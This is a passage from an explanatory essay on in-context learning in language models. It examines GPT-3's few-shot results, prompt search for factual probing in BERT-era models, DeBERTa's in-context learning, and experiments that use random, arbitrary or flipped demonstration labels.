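Brown and colleagues argue that GPT-3 seems to learn the puzzles from the prompt, because it can rarely do them zero-shot and they are too artificial to be common on the web. For this puzzle, the zero-shot failure is weak evidence. All five puzzles came with the same instruction, to "unscramble the letters into a word", but here the letters were already in order, so a model that followed the instruction literally would give the wrong kind of answer. The misleading instruction can't explain why the small models failed, though, since 100 demonstrations should have made the task clear.

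A small model might also fail because it can't spell. A common word is often a single token, and inserting symbols breaks it into separate letters and punctuation marks. To write "succession", the model must have learned which letters make up a token that it normally processes whole. A small model could infer the rule from the demonstrations without having learned this.

The results on rotated letters support the same conclusion. Most people would find that puzzle harder than removing symbols, yet the small models did much better on it, scoring 4.63% against 0.11% at 125 million parameters and 9.27% against 0.28% at 350 million. Only the full-size GPT-3 was clearly better at removing symbols. Rotation leaves most of the word in one piece ("inevitab"), so a model may recognize the fragment without knowing how it is spelled. If so, the symbol puzzle tests spelling at least as much as learning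 from a prompt, and the jump from 0.11% to 67.2% overstates how much better the full-size GPT-3 is at using demonstrations.

The rotation scores are also the best sign that the smallest model gets something from demonstrations of an unfamiliar task, since its score rose from 62 words to 463. It may have learned only that the answer is an ordinary word with roughly the same letters, which is less than learning to rotate but still some learning. No model could restore words spelled backwards, and GPT-3 got only 0.44% of those right.

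In arithmetic, a model can score above zero without any ability to calculate. The two-digit multiplication questions used numbers from 0 to 99, so a model that always answers "0" gets 2% right. With up to 50 demonstrations, the four smallest models scored between 1.4% and 2.9%. In subtraction without demonstrations, all four scored exactly 1.25%, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question. The 1.3-billion-parameter model showed a trace of ability in two-digit addition, scoring 4.5% when always answering "99" would get about 1%. On three-digit addition, every model up to 6.7 billion parameters scored below 1%.

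### How weak the ability is

GPT-2 scores 0.2565 on CORE, a more modern set of few-shot tests. According to nanochat's *core metric*, a documentation page for a program that trains small language models, CORE combines several kinds of test, all with few-shot prompts. A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect answers, so GPT-2's score would correspond to about 63% right on a test with two options and about 44% on one with four.

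That is well above guessing, but the score again doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed. Someone could find out cheaply by training a model of this standard and running every test with and without demonstrations. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and that nanochat now beats GPT-2's CORE score for about $73.

In the GPT-3 results, small models gain little from demonstrations on tests where the researcher compares the probabilities of fixed options. At 1.3 billion parameters, demonstrations changed accuracy from 54.7% to 54.9% on HellaSwag and from 75.1% to 74.3% on PIQA, a test of everyday physics. Accuracy fell from 44.1% to 40.6% on analogies from an old college entrance exam, still twice the score for guessing, but rose about five points on easy science questions. The model can't ramble or answer in the wrong language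 on these tests, so demonstrations have fewer mistakes to prevent.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) found a similar divide in newly trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Cutting the number of demonstrations from three to one made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks. The researchers also tested the models on 19 short tasks, taken from Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors, that require inferring the relation between words, such as a word and its opposite. On these tasks, cutting the demonstrations from ten to one clearly hurt the two larger models but hardly affected the smallest.

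They then shuffled the labels in the demonstrations. Again the two larger models got clearly worse and the smallest barely changed. The study concludes that bigger models rely more on the pairing of inputs with answers. The smallest model may have barely changed partly because its scores were already low. The results for the other two are more informative, and show that by half a billion parameters, models use the pairings in their prompts rather than only picking up an answer format.

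Below that point, training is an obstacle as well as size. Garg and colleagues' regression network was far smaller and still learned from its prompts, but it was trained only to do that. A text model with 125 million parameters gets much less training on demonstrations, and its weights must also store English and facts.

Further training with demonstrations changes how small models behave, according to *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026). The study fine-tuned models to extract relations from text, such as who is related to whom in a novel, using prompts with two demonstrations for some models and none for others. With demonstrations in both training and testing, SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters, gained 14 to 21 points of F1 (a score that penalizes both missed and invented relations). Models with 3 billion parameters gained less than 2 points on average, excluding two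 that failed anomalously without demonstrations.

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers also tested the models trained with demonstrations on prompts without any. Write $F_{t,p}$ for the score of a model that saw $t$ demonstrations per prompt in training and $p$ in testing. Then

$$F_{2,2} - F_{0,0} = (F_{2,2} - F_{2,0}) + (F_{2,0} - F_{0,0})$$

The first bracket is how much the model loses when the demonstrations are removed, and the second is how much it still gains from its training once they are gone. Most of the effect was in the first bracket, especially in models with under a billion parameters. Training with demonstrations had mainly made the models depend on them and had taught them little more about extracting relations.

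The study shows that a model the size of SmolLM2-360M can make heavy use of two examples, but not how well this model used demonstrations before the training, which changed its weights. For untuned models of roughly 350 million to 1.5 billion parameters, "weak" in-context learning means that demonstrations can bring out translation ability or trivia knowledge that the model already has, often with large gains. The benefit does not extend to three-digit sums or to comparing word senses, where demonstrations only got the models to answer in the right form. At 125 million parameters, even the help with translation and trivia is small and unreliable.

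## Prompts and stored knowledge in BERT-era models

Between 2018 and 2020, most researchers who worked with language models used a different kind from GPT-2, the masked language model. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. In training, a program hides some of the words in a passage and the model has to fill them in. A model of GPT's type sees only the text before the word it is predicting, whereas a masked model also sees the text after it. For a passage of $N$ tokens, it estimates

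$$p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, \dots, w_N)$$

People normally fine-tuned BERT for one task at a time. But a model that fills in blanks can also answer questions without fine-tuning, if someone writes the question as a sentence with a blank. Given "Dante was born in ____.", BERT assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the most probable word counts as its answer. The correct answer here is "Florence".

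Researchers spent about two years looking for better wordings for such sentences, using the same model and mostly the same test. Their results are a rare record of how much a score can rise when only the prompts improve.

### From handwritten prompts to automatic search

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced a test called LAMA. Its largest part has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, under 41 relations such as place of birth, religion and manufacturer. They wrote one sentence by hand for each relation, such as "x was born in y", then filled in x and left y blank. They kept only facts whose answer is a single token.

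The smaller version of BERT, with 110 million parameters, got 31.1% of the facts right. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. The larger version, with 340 million parameters, scored 32.3%. Some of its errors were near misses, such as completing "English bulldog is a subclass of ____" with "dogs" when the database has "dog". BERT ranked the right answer among its top ten about 60% of the time. Petroni and colleagues found that other wordings worked better for some relations, so they described the scores as a lower bound on the models' stored knowledge.

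In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and object of a known fact and turned the words connecting them into prompts. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. For each relation, they chose the prompt that worked best on a separate set of facts. The score for the smaller BERT rose to 34.1%, or to 39.6% when they combined the predictions from many prompts. For religion, replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" added 60 points. For the position a footballer plays, changing "plays in y position" to "plays at y position" added 23 points.

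Then Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, had a program write the prompts. It places a few adjustable words, called trigger tokens, between the subject and the blank, and improves them one at a time:

1. Start with placeholders as the trigger tokens.
2. Run BERT on a batch of facts with known answers. For one trigger token, calculate how the log probability of the right answers would change if the vector that represents the token moved slightly in any direction. This is the gradient.
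3. Use the gradient to estimate how much each word $w$ in the vocabulary would help in that position, by multiplying it with the word's own vector $\mathbf{e}_w$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \mathbf{e}_w \cdot \nabla \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

4. These estimates are rough, so take the highest-scoring words, try each one on a new batch of facts, and keep the best.
5. Repeat this many times, test each version on facts set aside for the purpose, and return the best prompt found.

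With seven trigger tokens, the smaller BERT scored 43.3%. The resulting prompts are hardly English; for example, the one for position reads "x ediatric striker ice baseman defensive y".

Shin and colleagues used the same method to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It raised BERT's accuracy from 63.2% with a handwritten prompt to 82.3%, and the accuracy of RoBERTa, a later masked model, from 85.2% to 91.4%. A fine-tuned BERT scored 93.5%. On paraphrase detection and on RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, neither handwritten nor automatic prompts did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues were right not to conclude that BERT lacks those abilities.

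BERT had the same weights when it scored 43.3% as when it scored 31.1% with the handwritten prompts, so those prompts seem to have missed more than a quarter of the facts that BERT could recall.

### How a prompt can supply the answer

AutoPrompt chose its words using up to 1,000 solved examples of each relation, which weakens this reading. None of those facts was in the test, and learning where Dante was born should not help anyone work out where John Donne was born. But the examples can reveal which answers are common. In LAMA, 60% of the native languages are French and 72% of the continents are Antarctica. A prompt that makes BERT more likely to predict "Antarctica" will raise the score even if BERT retrieves nothing about the place in question.

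Shin and colleagues foresaw the problem and barred AutoPrompt from using proper nouns or any answer from the training facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that this was not enough. AutoPrompt's prompt for a musician's genre is "x freaking genre orchestra fiction acid y", and it makes BERT answer "jazz" more than 95% of the time. AutoPrompt scores 55.3% on genre, which is about the share of musicians in the test who play jazz, while the handwritten prompt scores 0.8%.

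Jiang's prompts have the same problem on a smaller scale. Changing "in" to "at" let BERT identify the positions of about 226 players instead of about 5, but by Zhong's figures all but one of those 226 were midfielders, the most common position. Adding "a" to the prompt for the office a person held made BERT answer "bishop" 51% of the time instead of 10%. Choosing one of 40 candidate prompts conveys only about five bits of information about the answers ($\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$), but that was evidently enough to favor the most common answer.

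As a control, Zhong and colleagues searched for prompts for a network with BERT's design but random weights. This network had not been trained on any text, so any right answers had to come from the facts used in the search. AutoPrompt got 0% right. Their own method, OptiPrompt, which adjusts the vectors in the prompt directly and doesn't require them to match real words, got about 20% right. On the trained BERT, OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on the full test, the highest score of any method.

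In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) changed the test. They built a new set of facts with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation is equally common. With the handwritten prompts, the larger BERT scored 30.4% on LAMA in their setup but only 16.5% on the new set. The five answers it gave most often for each relation made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and still made up 52% on the new set, even though the five most common correct answers covered under 8% of the new facts. It also gave similar answers when the researchers hid the subject of the sentence.

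Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT is mostly guessing, and that prompts score better when the guesses they produce match how often each answer appears in the test. On questions about the city where a person worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11%.

They overstate this. Always giving the most common answer on the balanced set would score under 2%, so a model that scores 16.5% must have stored many facts. Some of the drop from 30.4% may also be due to the new set's rarer answers, which would have appeared less often in BERT's training data. The odd prompt for workplaces may help partly because it gets BERT to answer with a city. When Cao and colleagues gave BERT solved examples for this relation, the share of its answers that were cities rose by 71 percentage points.

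### When a better prompt counts as elicitation

A right answer can come from what the model learned in training, from the prompt, or from the question itself, as when the question asks who makes the BMW E9. Only the first is knowledge the model already had. To find out which answers depend on that knowledge, one can run the same prompt search, with the same data, on an untrained version of the model and see which questions it still answers correctly.

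A better prompt elicits a model's stored knowledge to the extent that it produces additional correct answers that nobody could work out from the question, the prompt and the data used to find the prompt alone. A prompt that a person rewords without looking at the answers meets this condition almost automatically, but a prompt found by searching over solved examples needs a control to check that the additional answers don't come from those examples.

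The control has to be at least as good at exploiting those examples as the search is. AutoPrompt's 0% on the random network would seem to clear it, yet on the real BERT it found a prompt for "jazz". A trained network is easier to steer, because its weights already connect words such as "orchestra" with kinds of music. Zhong and colleagues therefore used three controls together. Two were versions of BERT with some or all of their weights randomized and then fine-tuned on the search data, and the third was a simple classifier that counts which words occur with which answers. If any of them got a fact right, Zhong and colleagues counted it as predictable. These are the smaller BERT's scores on the two groups of facts:

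| Prompts | All facts | Predictable facts (10,546) | Other facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, one prompt per relation | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt, five trigger tokens | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt scored 27 points higher than the handwritten prompts on the predictable facts and 2.4 points higher on the others. By the rule, only the 2.4-point gain is good evidence that BERT had stored more knowledge than the handwritten prompts had shown. On the relations about capital cities, where guessing a common answer is useless, searching for prompts lowered the score from 68% with handwritten prompts to 65% with Jiang's and 58% with AutoPrompt's.

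Some individual gains remain on the less predictable facts. For religion, one of Jiang's paraphrased prompts raised accuracy on these facts from 1.4% to 35.6%. AutoPrompt reached only 14.6% on them, although it got every predictable fact right.

The rule is strict because it excludes every fact that a control can guess, and BERT may well know many of those facts. It may also let some guessable facts through, since the last column excludes only those that three particular controls could predict, and a better control might have predicted more. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points in that column is more suspect than AutoPrompt's 2.4. AutoPrompt's five tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 30,000, carry at most 75 bits, enough to suggest a few favored answers. OptiPrompt can adjust 768 numbers in every vector of its prompt, which leaves room for much subtler patterns.

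The objection also applies to the original handwritten prompts, because BERT can get some of them right by guessing common answers. The 31.1% score is therefore a lower bound on the share of facts for which BERT can produce the right answer, but not on the share it has stored.

Demonstrations give better evidence of stored knowledge than optimized prompts do. Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii," before a sentence with a blank, such as "Steve Jobs was born in ____." The larger BERT's score rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. They made sure that none of the ten examples contained the right answer, so BERT could not have copied it from them.

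The demonstrations showed BERT what kind of answer to give. For citizenship, the handwritten prompt was "x is y citizen", and the smaller BERT filled it in with "Danish" for a Norwegian politician. Even "Norwegian" would have been wrong, because the correct answers in LAMA are country names. Both versions of BERT scored 0% on this relation with the handwritten prompt, and demonstrations raised the larger one's score by 43 points. But demonstrations didn't help BERT choose among answers of the right kind. Among answers of the same type, the correct one rose in rank in 33% of cases and fell in 31%. This is a clear case of task location in a 2018 model about the size of the second-smallest model in the GPT-3 paper.

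The gap between what a model stores and what a single prompt brings out persists in models newer than BERT. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested many prompts per fact on both masked models and newer ones, and found that models hold more knowledge than even the best single prompt reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, such as the original document cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it can answer however the question is worded, including in reverse. The paper concludes that recall is now the bottleneck. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that models of every size it tested, including frontier models, are sensitive to the wording of multiple-choice questions.

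### Training small masked models on a few examples

If masked models knew more than their prompts showed, they might also match GPT-3 at few-shot tasks. Within months of GPT-3's release, Schick and Schütze (2020) claimed that they could, in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), rewrites a classification task as filling in a blank. For a film review, PET could add "It was ____." and treat "great" as positive and "terrible" as negative. It then fine-tunes the model to fill in the right word.

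ALBERT, a masked model with 223 million parameters, scored an average of 74.1 on SuperGLUE when trained with PET on 32 labelled examples of each task. This was similar to the score of the full-size GPT-3 with 32 demonstrations, and 18 points above that of the GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters.

The models differ less in size than their parameter counts suggest. ALBERT's layers share their weights, so it does as much computation as a model with many more parameters. PET also learns from unlabelled examples, which GPT-3's prompts didn't include. On WiC, a test of word meaning, ALBERT scored 52.4%, barely above guessing, and GPT-3 also did poorly.

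Gao, Fisch and Chen's *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) brought the two approaches closer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a few examples per class, but generated the patterns automatically and added demonstrations to the input. This worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

Both methods change the model's weights, so neither is in-context learning. They cannot show that ALBERT or RoBERTa would have done these tasks from a prompt alone. PET also needs a newly trained model for each task, whereas GPT-3 needed only a new prompt. The methods are better evidence about where the ability to do the tasks came from. Thirty-two yes-or-no labels contain at most 32 bits, far too little to teach a model to read a passage and answer questions about it, so ALBERT must have learned most of that from its original training. A high SuperGLUE score was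 therefore not good evidence that GPT-3's size had produced a new ability to understand text, though the way GPT-3 got its score might have been new.

### DeBERTa with GPT-3's prompts

A test of that requires giving a masked model demonstrations without changing its weights. Samuel (2024) did this with DeBERTa in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*. Microsoft introduced DeBERTa about a month after GPT-3, and DeBERTa's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters.

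A masked model can't continue a text by itself, so Samuel added a blank after the prompt, had DeBERTa fill it in, added another blank, and so on. DeBERTa's training texts had always ended with a marker, and when the marker came right after the blank, the model tended to finish the sentence too early. Samuel put two more blanks between the blank and the marker to prevent this.

With one demonstration, DeBERTa scored 23.7 BLEU translating from German into English. With a 2019 method that repeatedly resamples words throughout the text, the same model scored at most 2.6. Someone who tested DeBERTa with the 2019 method in 2020 would have concluded that it couldn't translate.

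Multiple-choice tests needed a different fix. The usual way to score an answer with a masked model is to hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens. This favors long words, because each piece of a long word is easy to guess from the others. By this measure, "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" is millions of times more likely than "super". Samuel also hid the two tokens after each scored token, which raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 80.9% to 87.1% on ReCoRD, a test where the model must find the name missing from a news item.

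Samuel used GPT-3's own prompts for everything except translation and compared DeBERTa with the GPT-3 model closest to it in size. "Several" means between 4 and 96 demonstrations, depending on the test:

| Test | GPT-3 design, 1.3 billion: none | One | Several | DeBERTa, 1.5 billion: none | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | 55.9 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
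| COPA (causes and effects) | 77.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 84.2% | 90.4% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 80.7% | 85.6% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 3.6 | 27.0 | 32.2 | 1.7 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| Natural Questions | 4.4% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 4.4% |

The GPT-3 translation scores differ slightly from those given earlier because Samuel used another version of BLEU. Brown and colleagues had also reported that the GPT-3 model scored zero on WiC, a SuperGLUE task, without demonstrations. Samuel changed this score to 50%, which removes a false gain from demonstrations.

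DeBERTa was better than the smaller GPT-3 model at understanding text and worse at translation and trivia. With one demonstration, it averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, close to the 68.9 of the full-size GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. But DeBERTa scored 65.4 without any demonstrations, so little of its score comes from in-context learning. It may do well because it can use the text on both sides of a blank. Samuel also estimates that training it took over three times as much computation as training the smaller GPT-3 model.

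Each model's gain from demonstrations is more relevant. On COPA and Winograd, demonstrations raised DeBERTa's accuracy by more than 11 points but didn't improve the GPT-3 model's. In translation, one example raised DeBERTa's score from 1.7 to 23.5. Samuel's translation prompt used the same kind of "French:" and "English:" layout that Reynolds and McDonell had found could replace demonstrations on Curie, but it clearly couldn't replace them on DeBERTa.

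When Samuel used the same number of demonstrations for every SuperGLUE task, most of DeBERTa's improvement came from the first four, and scores fell from eight onward. Samuel thinks this is because DeBERTa was trained on texts of at most 512 tokens. Samuel also didn't run GPT-3's word puzzles, so the scores come mostly from tasks that could have appeared in DeBERTa's training data. The closest test to a new task used a few invented words. Given a definition of a "Burringo" as a car with very fast acceleration, DeBERTa wrote, "We were driving a very fast Burringo."

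The ability was in DeBERTa's weights for years before Samuel published a way to bring it out. Meanwhile, many researchers had given up on masked models, partly because they thought only models of GPT's type could learn in context. Samuel's result is stronger evidence than PET that GPT-3's use of demonstrations didn't depend on its size or its type of training. It doesn't show that earlier models had the ability, since DeBERTa came out at almost the same time as GPT-3. Cao's result with BERT is the best evidence from masked models that they did.

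Later studies have extended Samuel's finding to other settings. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) trained a masked model on artificial problems like those of Garg and colleagues. The model learned unseen linear functions from examples about as well as a GPT-2-style model, and also matched it on harder functions. *GPT or BERT* (2024) trained small language models on ordinary text, some to predict the next word, some to fill in blanks, and some to do both. In its test of in-context learning, the models trained both ways scored 0.5 to 5.7 points higher than always giving the most common answer would, while those trained in only one way scored lower than that baseline.

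## Whether a few-shot advantage that grows with model size counts against elicitation

A chart near the start of the GPT-3 paper shows each of the eight models' average score on 42 benchmarks. Scores without demonstrations rise steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rise faster. In the caption, Brown and colleagues write that this demonstrates that larger models are better at in-context learning. In the main text, they more cautiously describe the widening gap as "perhaps suggesting that larger models are more proficient meta-learners" and warn readers not to treat the average as a rigorous benchmark.

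The chart is the starting point for an objection to the view that demonstrations only locate a task the model already knows:

1. The larger the model, the more demonstrations raise its score.
2. If demonstrations only located a known task, they would raise the scores of all models by about the same amount.
3. So demonstrations must do more than that in large models, and the likeliest candidate is that they teach the task.
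4. GPT-3 differed from earlier models mainly in size, so its ability to learn from demonstrations was new.

Step 1 is true of some benchmarks and false of others. Step 2 is false, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

### How a gain can grow without learning

Suppose a model's score depends on two things. Skill is the percentage of questions it gets right when it attempts the intended task, and recognition is the chance that it attempts that task at all:

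$$\text{score} = \text{skill} \times \text{recognition}$$

Now suppose demonstrations raise recognition from 0.3 to 0.9 in every model and leave skill unchanged. A model with a skill of 20 goes from 6 to 18, a gain of 12 points. A model with a skill of 60 goes from 18 to 54, a gain of 36. The better model gains three times as much, even though recognition rose equally in both and neither learned anything.

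Both scores tripled, so their ratio is more informative than their difference. The ratio works on tests where a model that misunderstands the task scores about zero. On a multiple-choice test, one would first have to subtract the score expected from guessing.

Even the ratio can't settle the question, because recognition may also change with model size. A larger model may understand a bare instruction better, which would shrink the ratio, or it may get more out of the same demonstrations, which would raise it. On LAMBADA, for example, demonstrations with a blank at the end helped the full-size GPT-3 and hurt the smallest model. The larger model was clearly better at using the demonstrations, but they still only showed it which task to do.

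Changing the labels in the demonstrations is a better test, because the two views then predict different trends:

| Labels | If demonstrations only locate the task | If larger models also learn from the pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Score rises with size, because skill does | Score rises with size |
| Random | Score rises with size in much the same way | Score rises less, or falls |
| Arbitrary, such as 0 and 1 | All models guess | Score approaches the score with correct labels |
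| Flipped | All models keep giving the original answers | Larger models give the flipped answers |

### Gains by size in the GPT-3 results

Brown and colleagues list every model's scores, so one can check both the gains and the ratios. The cleanest cases are three sets of factual questions, where guessing scores close to zero and 64 solved questions can't teach a model the answers to other questions:

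| Test | Measure | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gain in points | 2.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | Ratio | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions | Gain in points | 1.1 | 5.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| Natural Questions | Ratio | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| WebQs | Gain in points | 3.7 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| WebQs | Ratio | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

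On WebQs, the gain is seven times as large for the full-size GPT-3 as for the smallest model, but the ratio of few-shot to zero-shot accuracy is about the same. We would expect this if the larger model had stored more facts and the demonstrations improved both models' accuracy in the same proportion. On TriviaQA, the gain grows up to 13 billion parameters and then falls by more than half. The full-size GPT-3 already answered 64.3% of the questions correctly without demonstrations, which left less room for improvement. These tests are counterexamples to step 2, because the gain grows over most of the size range on tasks where the demonstrations contain almost nothing to learn.

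On SuperGLUE, whether the few-shot advantage grows with model size depends on the number of demonstrations. The gain in average score from 32 demonstrations grows from 9.6 points for the smallest model to 15.0 for the largest, while the gain from one demonstration shrinks from 13.8 to 10.7.

The average gain on SuperGLUE shrinks with model size only because of two tests, WiC and CB. Most of the smallest model's improvement came from these tests, where it scored zero until a demonstration showed it how to answer. The full-size GPT-3 also started from zero on WiC, but it scored 46% on CB without demonstrations, so it had less to gain from learning the format. On the other six tests, the average gain grows from −1.4 points for the smallest model to 6.6 for the full-size one with 32 demonstrations, and from 0.4 to 3.8 with one.

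The few-shot advantage on SuperGLUE does grow with model size, but BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, accounts for over 40% of the 6.6 points. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 60.5% on BoolQ, worse than the 67.1% of a model with 2.7 billion parameters. With demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 77.5%. Much of that gain probably came from correcting a misinterpretation of the zero-shot prompt.

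As models get larger, the few-shot advantage grows most on arithmetic and word puzzles, which make up 15 of the 42 benchmarks in the chart. On the five word puzzles, the average gain rises from 1.1 points to 27.4. On three-digit addition, demonstrations raised the full-size GPT-3 from 34.2% to 80.4%, while the smallest model stayed near zero. On HellaSwag, PIQA and both sets of ARC science questions, demonstrations changed the scores of the smallest and largest models by less than 1.5 points. Averaging these results gives a smooth curve that describes few of the individual tests.

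The puzzles and sums are the best remaining support for the objection, because the models would have seen these tasks less often in training. But larger models are also better at spelling and arithmetic, and the scores can't separate that greater skill from learning in context.

### Random and arbitrary labels

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared correct, random and arbitrary labels in models of different sizes. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and models with up to 66 billion parameters from two open families, OPT and LLaMA. The 16 datasets covered sentiment, toxic language, topics, and relations between sentences, such as whether one implies the other.

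With arbitrary labels, the prompt did not describe the task and used a number for each category. The models associated 0 with "negative", so the researchers reassigned the numbers for every test question. A model could then do better than chance only by using the pairings of examples and numbers in the prompt.

With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models got larger and as the number of demonstrations grew. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest models were better than guessing, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. In the smallest models, correct labels were hardly better than random ones, which agrees with what Min and colleagues had found. But the gap between correct and random labels widened in larger models, because accuracy with correct labels went up.

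With arbitrary labels, the small models did about the same regardless of the number of demonstrations, and usually worse than with random labels. The large models improved with every increase in size or in the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the full-size GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but still did worse with arbitrary labels than with correct ones. The OPT results varied a lot between prompts.

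Pan and colleagues conclude that small models can recognize a task almost as well as large ones, but that only large models can learn a new mapping. The evidence for the second claim is good. Greater skill at judging sentiment would raise accuracy with both correct and arbitrary labels, so it can't easily explain why the gap between the two closed. Larger models must have made better use of the pairings between inputs and labels.

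The first part, that recognition does not change with model size, is more doubtful. If random labels tested only recognition, accuracy should have risen with size, because larger models are generally better at the tasks themselves. It probably stayed flat because the larger models were also more influenced by the labels, which were wrong half the time or more, and this offset their greater skill. The flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the claim.

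Even the large models learn little, because the prompt only has to show which number stands for which familiar category. Consistent with this, accuracy with arbitrary labels rose more steeply on sentiment than on the harder task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models might be mapping the demonstrations back to concepts from training, which would be an advanced kind of task recognition.

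### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to go against what the words mean. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tried this test on several families of OpenAI models and on Google's PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. It used six datasets, with 16 demonstrations per category, and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that had learned the flipped rule would score well below 50%.

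The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Flipping every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model had learned most of the rule. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for PaLM models, but only to about 50% for GPT-3 models, even at 175 billion parameters, so Wei and colleagues class all the GPT-3 models as "small".

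This is a problem for step 4 of the objection. If real learning requires following flipped labels, the original GPT-3 didn't have that ability. Like GPT-J in the earlier experiments, it stopped giving the original answers but didn't adopt the new rule. Yet in Pan's test, the same model could use arbitrary labels as well as correct ones. Whether GPT-3 had learned to learn depends on which of these abilities we require.

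Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". This lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones, as in Pan's study. On some datasets, accuracy rose abruptly with model size. On RTE, the two smaller PaLM models did no better than chance, while the largest did well. On a hate-speech dataset, two of OpenAI's Codex models scored at chance and a third scored above 80%.

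These jumps may not come from a better ability to learn from demonstrations. In the GPT-3 paper, only the full-size model was convincingly better than guessing on RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, even with ordinary answers. A model that can't do this task will also fail when the answers are "foo" and "bar", however well it uses demonstrations. On four other datasets, including film reviews and financial news, even small models did better than guessing when the labels were meaningless.

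These models also differ in more than size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its Codex and instruction-tuned models, so Wei and colleagues had to assume their order by size. The PaLM models make a cleaner comparison because they share their training data and differ only in size.

The PaLM models also show how much training matters at a fixed size. Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points, almost to the level of the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. But with flipped labels, none of the tuned PaLM models scored below chance, as a model that consistently followed the flipped labels would, even at 540 billion parameters. Tuning had made them better at learning new labels and worse at reversing familiar ones. Tuning doesn't always have the second effect, since *text-davinci-002* was instruction-tuned and flipped its answers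 more than PaLM did.

### An explanation from noise

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation of why wrong labels affect larger models more. They analyse a simplified transformer trained on linear functions, much like the ones in Garg's experiments. They define its size, $r$, as the number of input directions it can use. The best small model uses only the directions in which the inputs vary most, while a larger model also uses others.

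Suppose the small model already covers every direction that matters for the task. If a larger model uses $r'$ directions, its error is higher by about

$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\left(\lVert s \rVert^2 + \sigma^2\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations, $\lVert s \rVert^2$ is the strength of the real pattern and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels. The extra directions have nothing to do with the task, but in a short prompt some will happen to line up with the labels, and the larger model will pick up those accidental patterns. With invented values of 1 for both the pattern and the noise, and 16 demonstrations, going from 4 directions to 12 adds (8 ÷ 16) × 2 = 1 to the error. With 160 demonstrations it adds only 0.1.

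When the task depends on directions that the small model leaves out, the larger model has an advantage that can outweigh the noise. Larger models can therefore be both better at unusual tasks and easier to distract.

Shi and colleagues found some support for this in Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. As they flipped more of the labels in a prompt with 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of the large models dropped sharply while that of the small ones barely changed. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each review in another test, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model mostly attended to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both the review and the added sentence.

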